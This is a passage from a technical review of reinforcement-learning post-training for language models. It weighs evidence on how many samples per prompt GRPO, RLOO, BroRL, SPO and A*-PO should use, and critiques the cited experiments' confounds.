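Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO does much the same thing with answers that the policy has just written. The algebra is easiest to see for RLOO. Writing S for an answer's score, as before, and rearranging the sum gives

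$$\hat g=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(S_i-S_j)$$

Each term compares two answers and pushes the policy toward the one with the higher reward. A group of K samples thus gives an average over all its pairs, and K = 2 gives just one pair. Ahmadian and colleagues had already pointed out in an appendix that RLOO with two samples is a contrastive loss weighted by the difference in reward.

For GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1, suppose that m answers are correct and n are wrong. The correct ones get an advantage of √(n/m) and the wrong ones −√(m/n). *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the resulting gradient, leaving out clipping:

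$$\hat g=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar S^{+}-\bar S^{-}\big)$$

Here S̄⁺ and S̄⁻ are the average scores of the correct and wrong answers. The direction is an average over pairs, as in DPO, but GRPO's weight depends on how many answers were correct and doesn't shrink when the policy already prefers the correct one.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a group is useful for supplying contrasts, not for estimating a baseline accurately, so two answers per prompt should be enough. I don't think this follows from the algebra.

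The pairwise form is another way to write the group baseline, so it has the same noise. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs in a single group but only eight when split into groups of two. In return, the smaller groups cover eight times as many prompts.

They also propose a reason why the noise should be low. They treat the wrong answer's score as a control variate, a noisy quantity that one subtracts so that shared noise cancels. This works only if the scores of correct and wrong answers are positively correlated, which Wu and colleagues expect because the same model wrote both answers to the same prompt. They don't measure the correlation, and there is reason to doubt it. Given the prompt, the two answers are independent draws, so their scores are uncorrelated. Across prompts with equal pass rates, any correlation should be negative: scores average to zero over all answers to a prompt, so the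 average score of the correct answers points the opposite way from that of the wrong ones. (GRPO's division by answer length makes this only approximate.)

They also show that with K = 2, a correct answer gets an advantage of +1 if the other answer is wrong and 0 if the other is also correct. Over many updates this averages to 1 − p, where p is the pass rate, which is the advantage a perfect baseline would give. In a very large group, GRPO would give √((1 − p)/p). At a pass rate of 0.1, the two values are 0.9 and 3. Reducing K from 16 to 2 therefore also removes most of GRPO's extra weight on hard and easy prompts, so a comparison between the two settings tests the change in weighting and the change in sample count together.

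### Two samples against sixteen on mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training sets were MATH and 7,500 questions sampled from DAPO-Math. The researchers tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem. The scores below are plain averages of the five accuracies.

| Model | Training set | Before training | K = 2 | K = 16 | Hours, K = 2 | Hours, K = 16 |
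|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B | MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| Distilled 1.5B | MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B | DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

According to Wu and colleagues, K = 2 retained 98.1% of the performance of K = 16 in 21% of the training time. The averages in the table give 97.4%, and both percentages include what the models could do before training. K = 2 achieved 94% of K = 16's improvement from training overall, and 85% for the distilled model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says K = 2 "matches" K = 16, which slightly overstates the result, since K = 16 had higher accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons. The six exceptions all involved the 7-billion-parameter model.

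The loss is still small for such a large saving. It is harder to tell whether the saving comes from the group size. Both settings used 512 answers per update, either 32 prompts with 16 answers each or 256 prompts with two. Both also went through the training questions ten times, so K = 16 generated 1.2 million answers over about 2,300 updates, while K = 2 generated 150,000 over about 290. To compensate for the fewer updates, Wu and colleagues gave K = 2 a learning rate eight times as high.

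They justify the higher learning rate for K = 2 by its larger batch, but that batch had more prompts and the same total number of answers. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the total mattered. The higher learning rate may explain much of what K = 2 learned in so few updates, and K = 16 might also have learned faster with a higher rate. A run with K = 16 that used its own tuned learning rate and stopped after 150,000 answers would separate the effect of group size from the effect of training for less time.

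In an additional experiment, Wu and colleagues dropped GRPO's normalisation and compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on MATH, again with a fixed number of passes through the data. All four followed a similar course, and the training reward was related to the total number of answers. If that holds generally, two answers to each of many prompts teach the policy about as much per answer as sixteen answers to each of a few. In that case, most of the time saved comes from generating only an eighth of the answers, and the other seven eighths would have added only a point or so.

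The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts fits this reading, averaging 57.7% for K = 2 and 57.8% for K = 16. The longer training with K = 16 mainly made the models more consistent on problems they could already sometimes solve.

Wu and colleagues also report that K = 2 was effective on geometry problems with images and on programming tasks. But with rewards of 0 or 1, the model learns nothing from a pair if both answers get the same reward, which is common on very hard prompts. Preference training rarely has this problem because a reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score, so Ahmadian and colleagues' results don't necessarily apply to mathematics.

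### Do further samples add new directions?

If answers to the same prompt produced nearly the same few gradient directions, further samples would be partly redundant. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, looked for this in a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which they trained with GRPO on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8. Every 50 updates, they stacked the gradient contributions of a group's answers into a matrix, one row per answer, for selected layers. They then computed the effective rank from the matrix's singular values σ:

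$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The effective rank of the gradients equals the number of directions they span if all are equally strong, and is lower if a few dominate. It was about 2 for all three group sizes. The result for K = 2 is uninformative, since two gradients can't have a rank above 2. The result for K = 8 is more surprising, because eight gradients made up mostly of independent noise would be nearly orthogonal and have a much higher effective rank. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the gradients cluster because answers to the same problem share much of their wording.

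They infer that increasing K brings diminishing returns. But further samples can still help when the rank is low, because the optimiser follows the sum of the rows, and more samples can give a better estimate of that sum within the same two directions. In their own runs, larger groups learned faster on GSM8K. They don't give the number of prompts per update, so the larger groups may also have had more data.

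Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found a similar pattern when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, groups of four samples gave higher accuracy than groups of two, and groups of eight were only marginally better still. Training with the smallest groups also produced the most erratic objective and moved the model furthest from the reference model.

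The choice between a critic and a group of samples made little difference in the same study. On GSM8K, the model scored 48.4% before training, 50.3% after PPO and 50.8% after GRPO. On MATH, PPO scored 25.1% and GRPO 24.7%. DAPO, without its filter for prompts whose answers all get the same reward, did best on GSM8K at 53.3%. It averages the loss over tokens instead of over answers and has looser clipping, so its lead isn't evidence about the number of samples.

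DAPO also normally has no KL penalty, and without one, training with K = 2 produced much larger gradients, moved the policy far from where it started, and gave poor accuracy. In Lian's experiments, smaller groups seem to have meant fewer answers per update, since each step took more computation as K rose. Wu and colleagues had no KL penalty in their analysis either, but they added prompts to fill the batch when groups were smaller, and training with K = 2 did not collapse.

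## The case for larger groups as the compute budget grows

Wu and colleagues ran fairly short experiments, with at most 1.2 million answers per run. People who favour larger groups accept that a few samples per prompt may be enough for runs of that length, but they argue that the best K rises with the compute budget. Their reason is that runs with small groups improve quickly and then level off, while runs with large groups start slowly but keep improving for longer.

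Cheng, Xie and colleagues provide the main evidence in *IsoCompute Playbook* (ICML 2026). They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours.

### How the best K changes with the budget

Cheng and colleagues measure the budget C by the number of answers that the policy generates over the whole run:

$$C=B\times K\times M$$

Here M is the number of updates. The fixed-budget formula for noise divides the answers in a single update between B and K. This budget also allows smaller updates and more of them.

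They sorted mathematics problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their main model, solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set has 6,000 problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the hard set has 5,000 problems it solved at most once. For each set, they measured progress on 300 separate validation problems, averaging the reward over four answers to each. They trained with GRPO and rewards of 0 or 1, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, B × K.

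The sweep covered K from 8 to 2,048 and B from 32 to 1,024, with at most 65,536 answers per update on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. For each K, Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to validation reward as a function of C. The best K at a given budget is the one with the highest curve there. On logarithmic axes, the best K also follows an S-shaped curve, climbing steadily as C grows and then leveling off.

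With 32 prompts per update, increasing the group size beyond 512 samples per prompt did not improve results on the easy set, even at 2,048. On the project's web page, Cheng and colleagues also report where the gains stopped for the hard set and the other two models. They chose new easy and hard problems for each of those two models to match what it could already do.

| Model | Training problems | K at which gains stopped |
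|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,000 easy | 512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500 easy | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 hard | 128 |
| Qwen3-4B | easy | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | hard | still improving at 32 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | easy | 16 |

The trend has the same direction throughout, but the points where it stops differ by a factor of 32. Copying Qwen2.5's value of 512 would be a serious mistake for someone training Llama on easy problems.

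Cheng and colleagues argue that the best K must stop rising because a given model can learn only so much from a fixed set of problems. With 500 problems, groups of 512 led to overfitting, and validation reward fell. The best K levels off at a lower value on hard problems, even though rare successes take more attempts to find. They attribute this to large groups using many answers on problems the model never solves, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems it sometimes solves.

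Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found the same trend over a narrower range in an earlier study, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with K = 4, 8, 16 and 32. For a given number of distinct problems, K = 32 gave the lowest error, as expected, since it generated eight times as many answers per problem as K = 4. For a given amount of computation, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups at high ones. Their count of computation covers only the training passes, but including generation shouldn't change the ranking, because it adds roughly the same proportion at every K. Neither study measures the budget in hours, and a large group can take more or less time than its sample count suggests.

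### Larger groups or larger batches

With B fixed at 32, each update uses 256 answers at K = 8 and 16,384 at K = 512, so the comparison behind the stopping point of 512 increased the total batch along with the group. Small batches allow many updates early on, but noise can slow their progress later, so batch size alone could produce much of the pattern. The comparison doesn't show that the additional answers should go to the same prompts rather than to new ones.

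Cheng and colleagues have two better tests of this. In one, they varied B with K fixed at 16, then varied K with B fixed at 32. On the easy set, changing K moved validation reward by 9.2%, and changing B moved it by only 1.9%. Bansal and colleagues found that the total B × K was what mattered, but if nothing else did, the two changes should have had similar effects. The full sweep, however, covers a 256-fold range of K and only a 32-fold range of B, so K had more room to make a difference.

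On the hard set, the figures were 3.1% for K and 2.2% for B (the web page gives 3.8% for K), which are too close to tell apart. With four answers to each of 300 problems, sampling error can reach almost one percentage point when the average reward is 0.1, and chance alone would make the gap between the best and worst of several runs larger than that.

The other test fixed the total at 8,192 answers per update. On the easy set, short runs (those with few updates) did better with many prompts and small groups, and long runs did better with few prompts and large groups. On the hard set, small groups were ineffective in short runs. Runs of intermediate length did better with more prompts and smaller groups, and the longest runs again did better with large groups.

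This test comes closest to isolating K, but it also changes how often the policy trains on each problem. At K = 8, an update uses 1,024 prompts, so six updates cover the 6,000 easy problems once. At K = 512, an update uses 16 prompts, and one pass takes 375 updates. By then, the run with K = 8 has gone through every problem 64 times.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the easy-set result to overfitting in runs that use many prompts per update. They recommend more prompts per batch if the policy will see each problem only once. With the total amount of training fixed, Tan and colleagues found no significant loss from repeating problems up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100. Sixty-four passes falls between those values. Large groups may therefore help partly because they use up a limited supply of problems more slowly, which would matter much less if new problems were plentiful.

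If such large groups are useful when the total is fixed, they must do something besides reducing gradient noise. The formula K* = 1 + √(V_w/V_b) gives a best K of 512 only when within-prompt noise is about 261,000 times as large as between-prompt noise, and the comparisons by Choi and colleagues made even a ratio in the hundreds look unlikely on mixed data.

### Sharpening and coverage

Cheng and colleagues propose that large groups help in different ways on easy and hard problems. To test this, they replaced average reward with two stricter measures. Best@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of four, and worst@4 is the share with four correct answers. For a problem with pass rate p, the expected values are

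$$\text{best@4}=1-(1-p)^4,\qquad \text{worst@4}=p^4$$

At p = 0.45, in the middle of the easy range, best@4 is already 0.91 but worst@4 is only 0.04, so the room for improvement is mostly in solving such a problem reliably. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of improvement "sharpening". On hard problems, the model first has to find any correct answer, and they call an increase in the share of problems it can solve "coverage".

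On the easy set, the best K was larger for worst@4 than for best@4, so the largest groups mainly helped with sharpening. The reverse was true on the hard set. On a further set of problems, which the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, groups of 256 gave better coverage than groups of 64 but could do worse on worst@4. The best K thus depends on whether the developer wants a model that can occasionally solve more problems or one that is more consistent.

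The coverage result needs an explanation beyond the number of samples. Suppose a run with K = 8 visits a problem 16 times while a run with K = 128 visits it once. Both generate 128 answers, so if the pass rate stays the same, they have the same chance of finding a correct one. A larger group can improve coverage only if the policy changes between visits or if the update uses a rare success differently.

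GRPO uses it differently. The gradient formula given earlier multiplies the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers by √(mn)/K, where m of the K answers in a group are correct and n are wrong. The table gives this weight averaged over random groups.

| Pass rate | K = 8 | K = 128 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.130 | 2.6 times |
| 0.45 | 0.461 | 0.496 | 1.1 times |

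For RLOO, the corresponding average is p(1 − p) at every K. Going from 8 to 128 samples with GRPO therefore shifts training toward hard problems as well as reducing noise. The shift comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, and it would produce some of the extra coverage even if large groups had no other advantage. Repeating the sweep with RLOO would show how much of the extra coverage comes from this shift.

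### Interference between prompts

Cheng and colleagues' theoretical starting point is a single problem whose possible answers each have their own adjustable weight. They adapt an earlier proof for this setting, which is called tabular because the policy is just a table of weights. After M updates, the expected gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward is of order

$$\frac{a}{KM}+\frac{b}{M}$$

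where a depends on gradient noise and b is a much smaller constant. For a fixed number of answers K × M, the first term doesn't change and the second shrinks as M grows. The budget should therefore go to small groups and many updates, which is the opposite of what they found on validation problems.

They attribute the discrepancy to interference, in which an update that helps on one problem hurts on another. Problems the model already solves produce useful gradients most often, and their updates can dominate training.

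As evidence, they compared pass rates on individual training problems after each run had generated the same number of answers. On the easy set, this took 16 passes through the problems at K = 8 and one pass at K = 128. Every problem started with a pass rate of at least 0.3, yet some ended close to zero in both runs. At K = 8, pass rates moved toward the extremes, with many problems near 1 and a persistent group near 0. At K = 128, they were spread more evenly. On the hard set, the gains at K = 8 were concentrated on a subset of problems, and more of the others stayed unsolved than at K = 128.

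The problems that became unsolvable are good evidence of interference, since training on one problem alone should rarely drive its pass rate from 0.3 to zero. It is less clear that larger groups reduce interference. Averaging more answers estimates a prompt's expected gradient more accurately, but increasing K does not remove a conflict between the expected gradients of two prompts.

The two runs also differ in other ways. If they used the same B, the run with K = 8 made 16 times as many updates at a quarter of the learning rate, so its weights could have moved up to four times as far. More training could by itself push pass rates toward 0 or 1. GRPO's heavier weighting of hard problems at large K would also make progress more even across problems.

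Cheng and colleagues report on the web page that smaller groups often gave higher reward on the training problems for the same budget. The tabular model, which has no separate validation problems, predicts this result. They warn that training reward is a biased measure because it comes from answers that the run also trains on, and because small groups allow more passes through the data. Even so, the tabular argument may fail mainly because it leaves out overfitting, and interference may explain less of the failure than the paper suggests.

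### Whether large groups do more than replace a critic

If large groups helped only by supplying a better baseline, a good critic could provide the same benefit with fewer samples. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 128 prompts per update. One run used 256 answers per prompt, another used 64, and a third generated 256 to compute the advantages but trained on a random 64 of them.

The run that trained on all 256 answers did best, and the third run did about as well as the one with 64, though the web page describes the same comparison as a small gain for the better baseline. The K − 1 rule predicts this, because a group of 64 already uses only 1.6% of its samples on the baseline, and using 256 answers for the baseline reduces the noise by only about 1%.

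Cheng and colleagues conclude that large groups help mainly through broader exploration, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the benefit comes from training on more answers. Using four times as many answers also cuts the within-prompt noise to about a quarter, and the three runs don't separate this effect from exploration.

Their experiment with PPO is more relevant to the critic. They tried K from 16 to 256 on the same model and problems, with little retuning for the new algorithm. On the hard set, larger groups consistently gave higher reward for the same number of answers. On the easy set, the gains levelled off earlier and the larger group sizes were harder to tell apart.

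The appendix describes this method as value-based PPO and contrasts it with GRPO's group baseline, which implies that the run trained a critic. But it doesn't give the critic's size, learning rate or λ, so readers can't judge how well the critic worked. If it did work, large groups have benefits beyond replacing a critic. The result also suggests that GRPO's weighting of hard problems doesn't fully explain coverage, since PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. CISPO, which uses a different form of clipping, also did better with moderate to large groups on the easy set.

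### Moving from 16 samples to 512

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested large groups on a model that had stopped improving. The model, Nvidia's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model ProRLv2, had gone through 3,000 updates, each with 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of about 25 million answers. Training then continued on 64 H100 processors, either with the same settings or with 128 prompts and 512 answers per prompt.

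| Stage | K | Further updates | Further answers (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Small groups | 16 | 225 | 4.4 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| Small groups | 16 | 535 | 10.4 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| Large groups | 512 | 107 | 11.2 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| Large groups | 512 | 134 | 14.1 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
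| Large groups | 512 | 191 | 20.0 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

After similar numbers of answers, large groups scored 0.6 points higher in both mathematics and code, and 1.3 points higher on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks. The large-group runs also took fewer hours and were still improving at the end. Liu and colleagues also compared the final models from about 140 hours of each kind of training, using more than 10,000 problem results. The average difference of 0.33 percentage points was statistically significant, but the test applies only to those two models and can't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

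When Liu and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 512 answers per prompt, they also raised the number of answers per update from 8,192 to 65,536 and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of this eightfold increase. A run with 4,096 prompts and 16 answers each would have shown whether the gain came from larger groups, because its batch size and learning rate would have been the same. Without that run, the larger batch is an equally plausible reason that the model started improving again after a plateau.

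The cause of the speedup is ambiguous in the same way. Generation rose from 36.5 to 72.4 answers per second, which Liu and colleagues attribute to fuller use of the processors and to reusing the stored computation for a shared prompt. Only the reuse depends on K, because more prompts would also have filled the processors. Over the whole run, including the training steps, answers per hour rose by about 47%.

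BroRL also subtracts each group's mean reward but divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. Its results therefore can't come from the per-group division that makes GRPO give more weight to hard problems at large K.

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for large groups as well. They consider a policy that chooses one token, with Q as the total probability of all correct tokens, and work out how a single update changes Q:

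$$\Delta Q=\frac{\eta}{K}\Big[(R_+-\omega)(1-Q)\,a_++(\omega-R_-)\,Q\,a_-+\omega\big(Q\,u_--(1-Q)\,u_+\big)\Big]$$

The learning rate is η, and the rewards for correct and wrong tokens are R₊ and R₋. The sums of squared probabilities are a₊ and a₋ for the correct and wrong tokens in the sample, and u₊ and u₋ for those outside it. The sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each multiplied by the token's probability, is ω.

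The first two terms, which come from raising the probability of correct tokens in the sample and lowering that of wrong ones, are never negative. The third can be negative because changing the probabilities of the sampled tokens also shifts those of all the others. If ω is positive, for example, the update lowers the probability of tokens outside the sample, including correct ones. A sample of K misses a token of probability p with probability (1 − p)^K, so the third term shrinks as K grows. At p = 0.01, the chance of a miss is 85% with 16 samples and 0.6% with 512.

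In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, Liu and colleagues found that Q rose faster with larger sample sizes. With very large sample sizes, no correct token lost probability. But every run lasted 1,000 updates, so the run with the largest sample size, 51,200, used 12,800 times as many samples as the run with the smallest.

The argument is hard to apply to whole answers. A solution of several thousand tokens may have a probability far below one in a billion, and 512 samples leave almost all such solutions untried. For plain REINFORCE, the average update also raises Q at any K if the step is small, because Q determines the expected reward. An update that lowers Q is then due to sampling noise, so the theory seems to describe a familiar problem in a new way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only two group sizes on a real model, and say that finding where returns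 diminish would require testing values such as 64, 256 and 1,024.

### Group sizes in practice

Two other comparisons found diminishing returns. *R³L* (2026) compares groups of 4, 8 and 16 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using five benchmarks that cover mathematics and tasks requiring several actions. It recommends 8 as a "practical sweet spot" for all four methods tested. *SALT* (2026) tests K from 2 to 256 with a fixed budget of answers, and finds diminishing returns for both GRPO and DAPO.

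*SALT* attributes this to gradient cancellation, in which the more varied gradients of larger groups increasingly work against each other. Because the paper proposes a fix for this problem, its evidence may be biased toward finding one, but it tests a wide range of K at a fixed budget. The best K could still rise with the budget despite diminishing returns. A best K of 8 at one budget is weak evidence about the best K for a run ten times as long, and Cheng and colleagues' own curves flatten too.

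Published training runs have used a wide range of values.

| Training run | Year | Parameters | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 2024 | 7 billion | 64 |
| ProRLv2 | 2025 | 1.5 billion | 16 |
| BroRL | 2025 | 1.5 billion | 512 |
| Li and colleagues, GRPO | 2026 | 30 billion | 8 and 16 |
| Choi and colleagues, DAPO | 2026 | 4 and 7 billion | 8 |

The fact that researchers chose these values doesn't show that they are optimal. The choice may reflect the available memory, a default in the training software or a setting copied from an earlier paper. For example, ProRLv2 used 16 samples per prompt for 3,000 updates. BroRL, which shares several authors with ProRLv2, then got better results from the same model with 512. The team has not reported a test of any value in between.

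## The case for one sample per prompt with a remembered baseline

RLOO and GRPO discard a group's rewards after each update, then estimate the prompt's expected reward from scratch with a new group when it comes up again. But a long training run visits most prompts many times, so the rewards from earlier visits could supply the baseline. A trainer that stores this estimate as one number per prompt needs no critic and only one new answer each time a prompt comes up.

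The stored baseline is fixed before the policy writes the new answer, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) confirms in a lemma. An outdated baseline therefore adds noise but no bias. The possible reduction in noise is limited, though. In the earlier example, one sample per prompt with a perfect baseline had only 22% less noise than the best group size.

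### How SPO tracks a pass rate

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, developed this idea into an algorithm called SPO, mainly for rewards of 0 or 1. SPO stores two numbers for each prompt, α and β, which act as weighted counts of past successes and failures. They are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and the estimated pass rate is its mean:

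$$\hat v=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Before training, the starting policy answers every prompt eight times. The share of correct answers sets v̂, and α + β starts at 8. Each later visit to a prompt has three steps:

1. The policy writes one answer, which gets reward r.
2. The advantage is r − v̂, using the estimate from before this answer.
3. SPO multiplies α and β by a forgetting factor ρ, then adds r to α and 1 − r to β.

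The forgetting factor ρ depends on how far the policy has moved since it last answered the prompt. Xu and Ding measure this distance D by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They set ρ = 2^(−D/D_half), where D_half is a constant, and keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96.

Suppose two of the eight initial answers were correct, so α = 2, β = 6 and v̂ = 0.25. If the next answer is correct, its advantage is 0.75. With ρ = 0.875, α becomes 0.875 × 2 + 1 = 2.75 and β becomes 0.875 × 6 = 5.25, which raises the estimate to 0.34. A wrong answer would have had an advantage of −0.25 and lowered the estimate to 0.22. With ρ = 0.96, the first change in the estimate is almost as large, but α + β grows toward 25, so later results move the estimate less.

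SPO normalizes the advantages across each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then trains with PPO's clipped loss. Every prompt in the batch has the same divisor, so SPO, unlike GRPO, doesn't give extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

The stored estimates also determine which prompts the policy sees. SPO picks each prompt with probability proportional to

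$$\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$$

A prompt with an estimated pass rate of 0.5 is 11 times as likely to be sampled as one with a rate of 0 or 1. The square root in the sampling weight is the standard deviation of the reward, and the noise formula also implies that samples should be allocated in proportion to it. SPO doesn't reweight the gradients to compensate, so the policy in effect trains on a different mix of problems.

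### How accurate the stored estimate is

If a prompt's pass rate and ρ stay constant, the variance of the tracker's estimate settles at s²(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where s² is the variance of the reward. This is s²/15 at ρ = 0.875 and s²/49 at ρ = 0.96. With one sample per prompt, the tracker is therefore as accurate as RLOO's baseline with 16 to 50 samples.

But training is supposed to change the pass rate. At ρ = 0.875, the results behind the tracker's estimate are on average eight visits old. If a pass rate near 0.5 rises by 0.02 per visit, the estimate falls 0.16 behind, and the tracker is only about as good as a group of seven samples.

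The lower limit on ρ makes this worse when visits are rare. Even when the policy has moved far between two visits, SPO keeps 87.5% of the old evidence, so the baseline takes about five visits to close half of the gap to the policy's current success rate. Xu and Ding sampled 2,048 prompts per round and made eight gradient updates in each. With a training set of 16,000 problems, five visits to a typical problem would take about 40 rounds.

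### SPO against GRPO on mathematics

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset and let the model run Python code while solving them. In each round, SPO drew one answer for each of 2,048 prompts and GRPO drew eight for each of 256, so both methods generated 2,048 answers. The table gives accuracy on five competition benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem. "Majority" is the share of problems whose most common final answer is correct, and "average" is the share of individual answers that are correct.

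| Benchmark | GRPO, majority | SPO, majority | GRPO, average | SPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 74.9 |
| AIME 25 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| BeyondAIME | 45.6 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 40.3 |
| BRUMO 25 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| HMMT 25 | 44.2 | 47.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Mean | 60.4 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 56.0 |

SPO leads by 3.4 points on majority accuracy but by only 0.3 on average accuracy. Before training, the model scored 57.1 on majority accuracy and 48.1 on average accuracy, so both methods raised average accuracy by nearly eight points. The largest gap between the methods, on BRUMO 25, is about two of its 30 problems.

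Xu and Ding take the majority result as a sign that SPO learns more repeatable solutions, but average accuracy, a more direct measure of repeatability, barely differs. They also report that SPO solved more problems at least once when allowed several attempts, by about 2.4 points on average. Since average accuracy is nearly equal, this suggests that SPO's correct answers were spread over more problems, which in Cheng and colleagues' terms is better coverage rather than sharpening.

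It is also unclear how much the remembered baseline contributed. SPO samples prompts by estimated difficulty, whereas standard GRPO samples them uniformly, and the two methods scale advantages differently. Xu and Ding didn't test SPO with uniformly sampled prompts or GRPO with SPO's prompt selection. But in smaller experiments, removing the tracker sharply reduced accuracy on AIME 25, so SPO does need a prompt-specific baseline.

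The other argument for SPO concerns groups in which every answer gets the same reward, so that all the advantages are zero. During training, the share of GRPO's samples in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. Trainers can keep sampling until a group has mixed rewards, but this takes considerable extra computation. SPO gets a nonzero advantage from almost every answer.

The share of uniform groups overstates the waste. With eight samples, a prompt with a pass rate of about 0.94 has a 60% chance of producing a uniform group. But SPO would usually give a correct answer to that prompt an advantage of only about 0.06, so it also learns little from most of those answers. The K − 1 rule already includes the groups with zero updates, and under that rule the extra within-prompt noise is 14% for RLOO with K = 8.

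### Waiting for slow answers

A group-based trainer also can't use a group until its slowest attempt finishes. This matters most for agents, which may call tools many times before finishing a task. Xu and Ding simulated a case in which most attempts finish within 133 seconds but a few take more than 400. The group-based trainer started six groups of eight and kept the first three groups to finish, which took 486 seconds. SPO started 48 separate attempts and kept the first 24 to finish, which took 112 seconds. Xu and Ding base their claim of a 4.35-fold gain in throughput on this comparison.

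Slow attempts do hold up whole groups. If one attempt in ten is slow, only 43% of groups of eight contain no slow attempt, so on average fewer than three of the six groups would finish quickly. But much of SPO's gain comes from discarding the slower half of its attempts. The proof that the gradient is unbiased assumes that the answers are ordinary draws from the policy, and the first 24 of 48 to finish are not. If a hard problem usually needs a long solution, training may rarely reward such a solution. The group-based trainer also favours fast prompts, but it keeps the slow answers in the groups it selects.

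A trainer could instead save slow answers for a later update, although they would then come from an older policy. The simulation also covers only the time to collect a batch, not the time to train on it.

### Initial samples and prompts that don't return

SPO generates eight answers per prompt to initialise its tracker, as many as GRPO with K = 8 generates in one pass through the data. If the run then visits each prompt eight times, half of its answers went into initialisation, and with 32 visits, a fifth of them did. The initial answers need no gradient computation. Other runs with the same starting model and prompts can reuse the resulting estimates, which Xu and Ding have published for their own experiments, but a new starting model requires new estimates.

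When they skipped this stage in their tests, accuracy dipped early in training, and the run never caught up with the one that had initial estimates.

If prompts never repeat, the tracker has no earlier results to use, and SPO would generate nine answers per prompt but train on only one. Two later methods use information from other prompts instead. *V0.5* (2026) uses a separately trained model to predict a prompt's pass rate from the policy's past results on other prompts. *BASIS* (2026) shares information between the prompts in a batch, and reports similar performance to methods that use several samples per prompt, with much less computation.

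### Estimating the value only once

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, also sample each prompt eight times before training, but they never update the estimate. Their method, A\*-PO, aims for the value of the best possible policy instead of the current one. When training includes a KL penalty of strength β (unrelated to SPO's β) for moving away from the reference policy, this value depends only on the reference policy's rewards:

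$$V^*(x)=\beta\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Training then draws one answer per prompt and minimises a squared error:

$$\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V^*(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

Differentiating this for a fresh answer gives, up to a constant, a REINFORCE step with V̂\* as the baseline and the KL penalty subtracted from the reward.

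In theory, V\* stays correct throughout training because it describes the end point, but Brantley and colleagues compute it with β = 1/2 and use β = 0.001 in the loss. For a prompt that the reference policy solves 25% of the time, β = 1/2 gives a value of 0.48, while β = 0.001 would give more than 0.99. A\*-PO's baseline is therefore better understood as a fixed number somewhat above the initial pass rate. It works reasonably well early on, but once the policy solves the prompt 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.48 gives about three times the noise of an exact one.

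This fits another of Xu and Ding's experiments, in which SPO outperformed A\*-PO on AIME 25. They attribute the difference to tool use, which moves the policy far from where it started.

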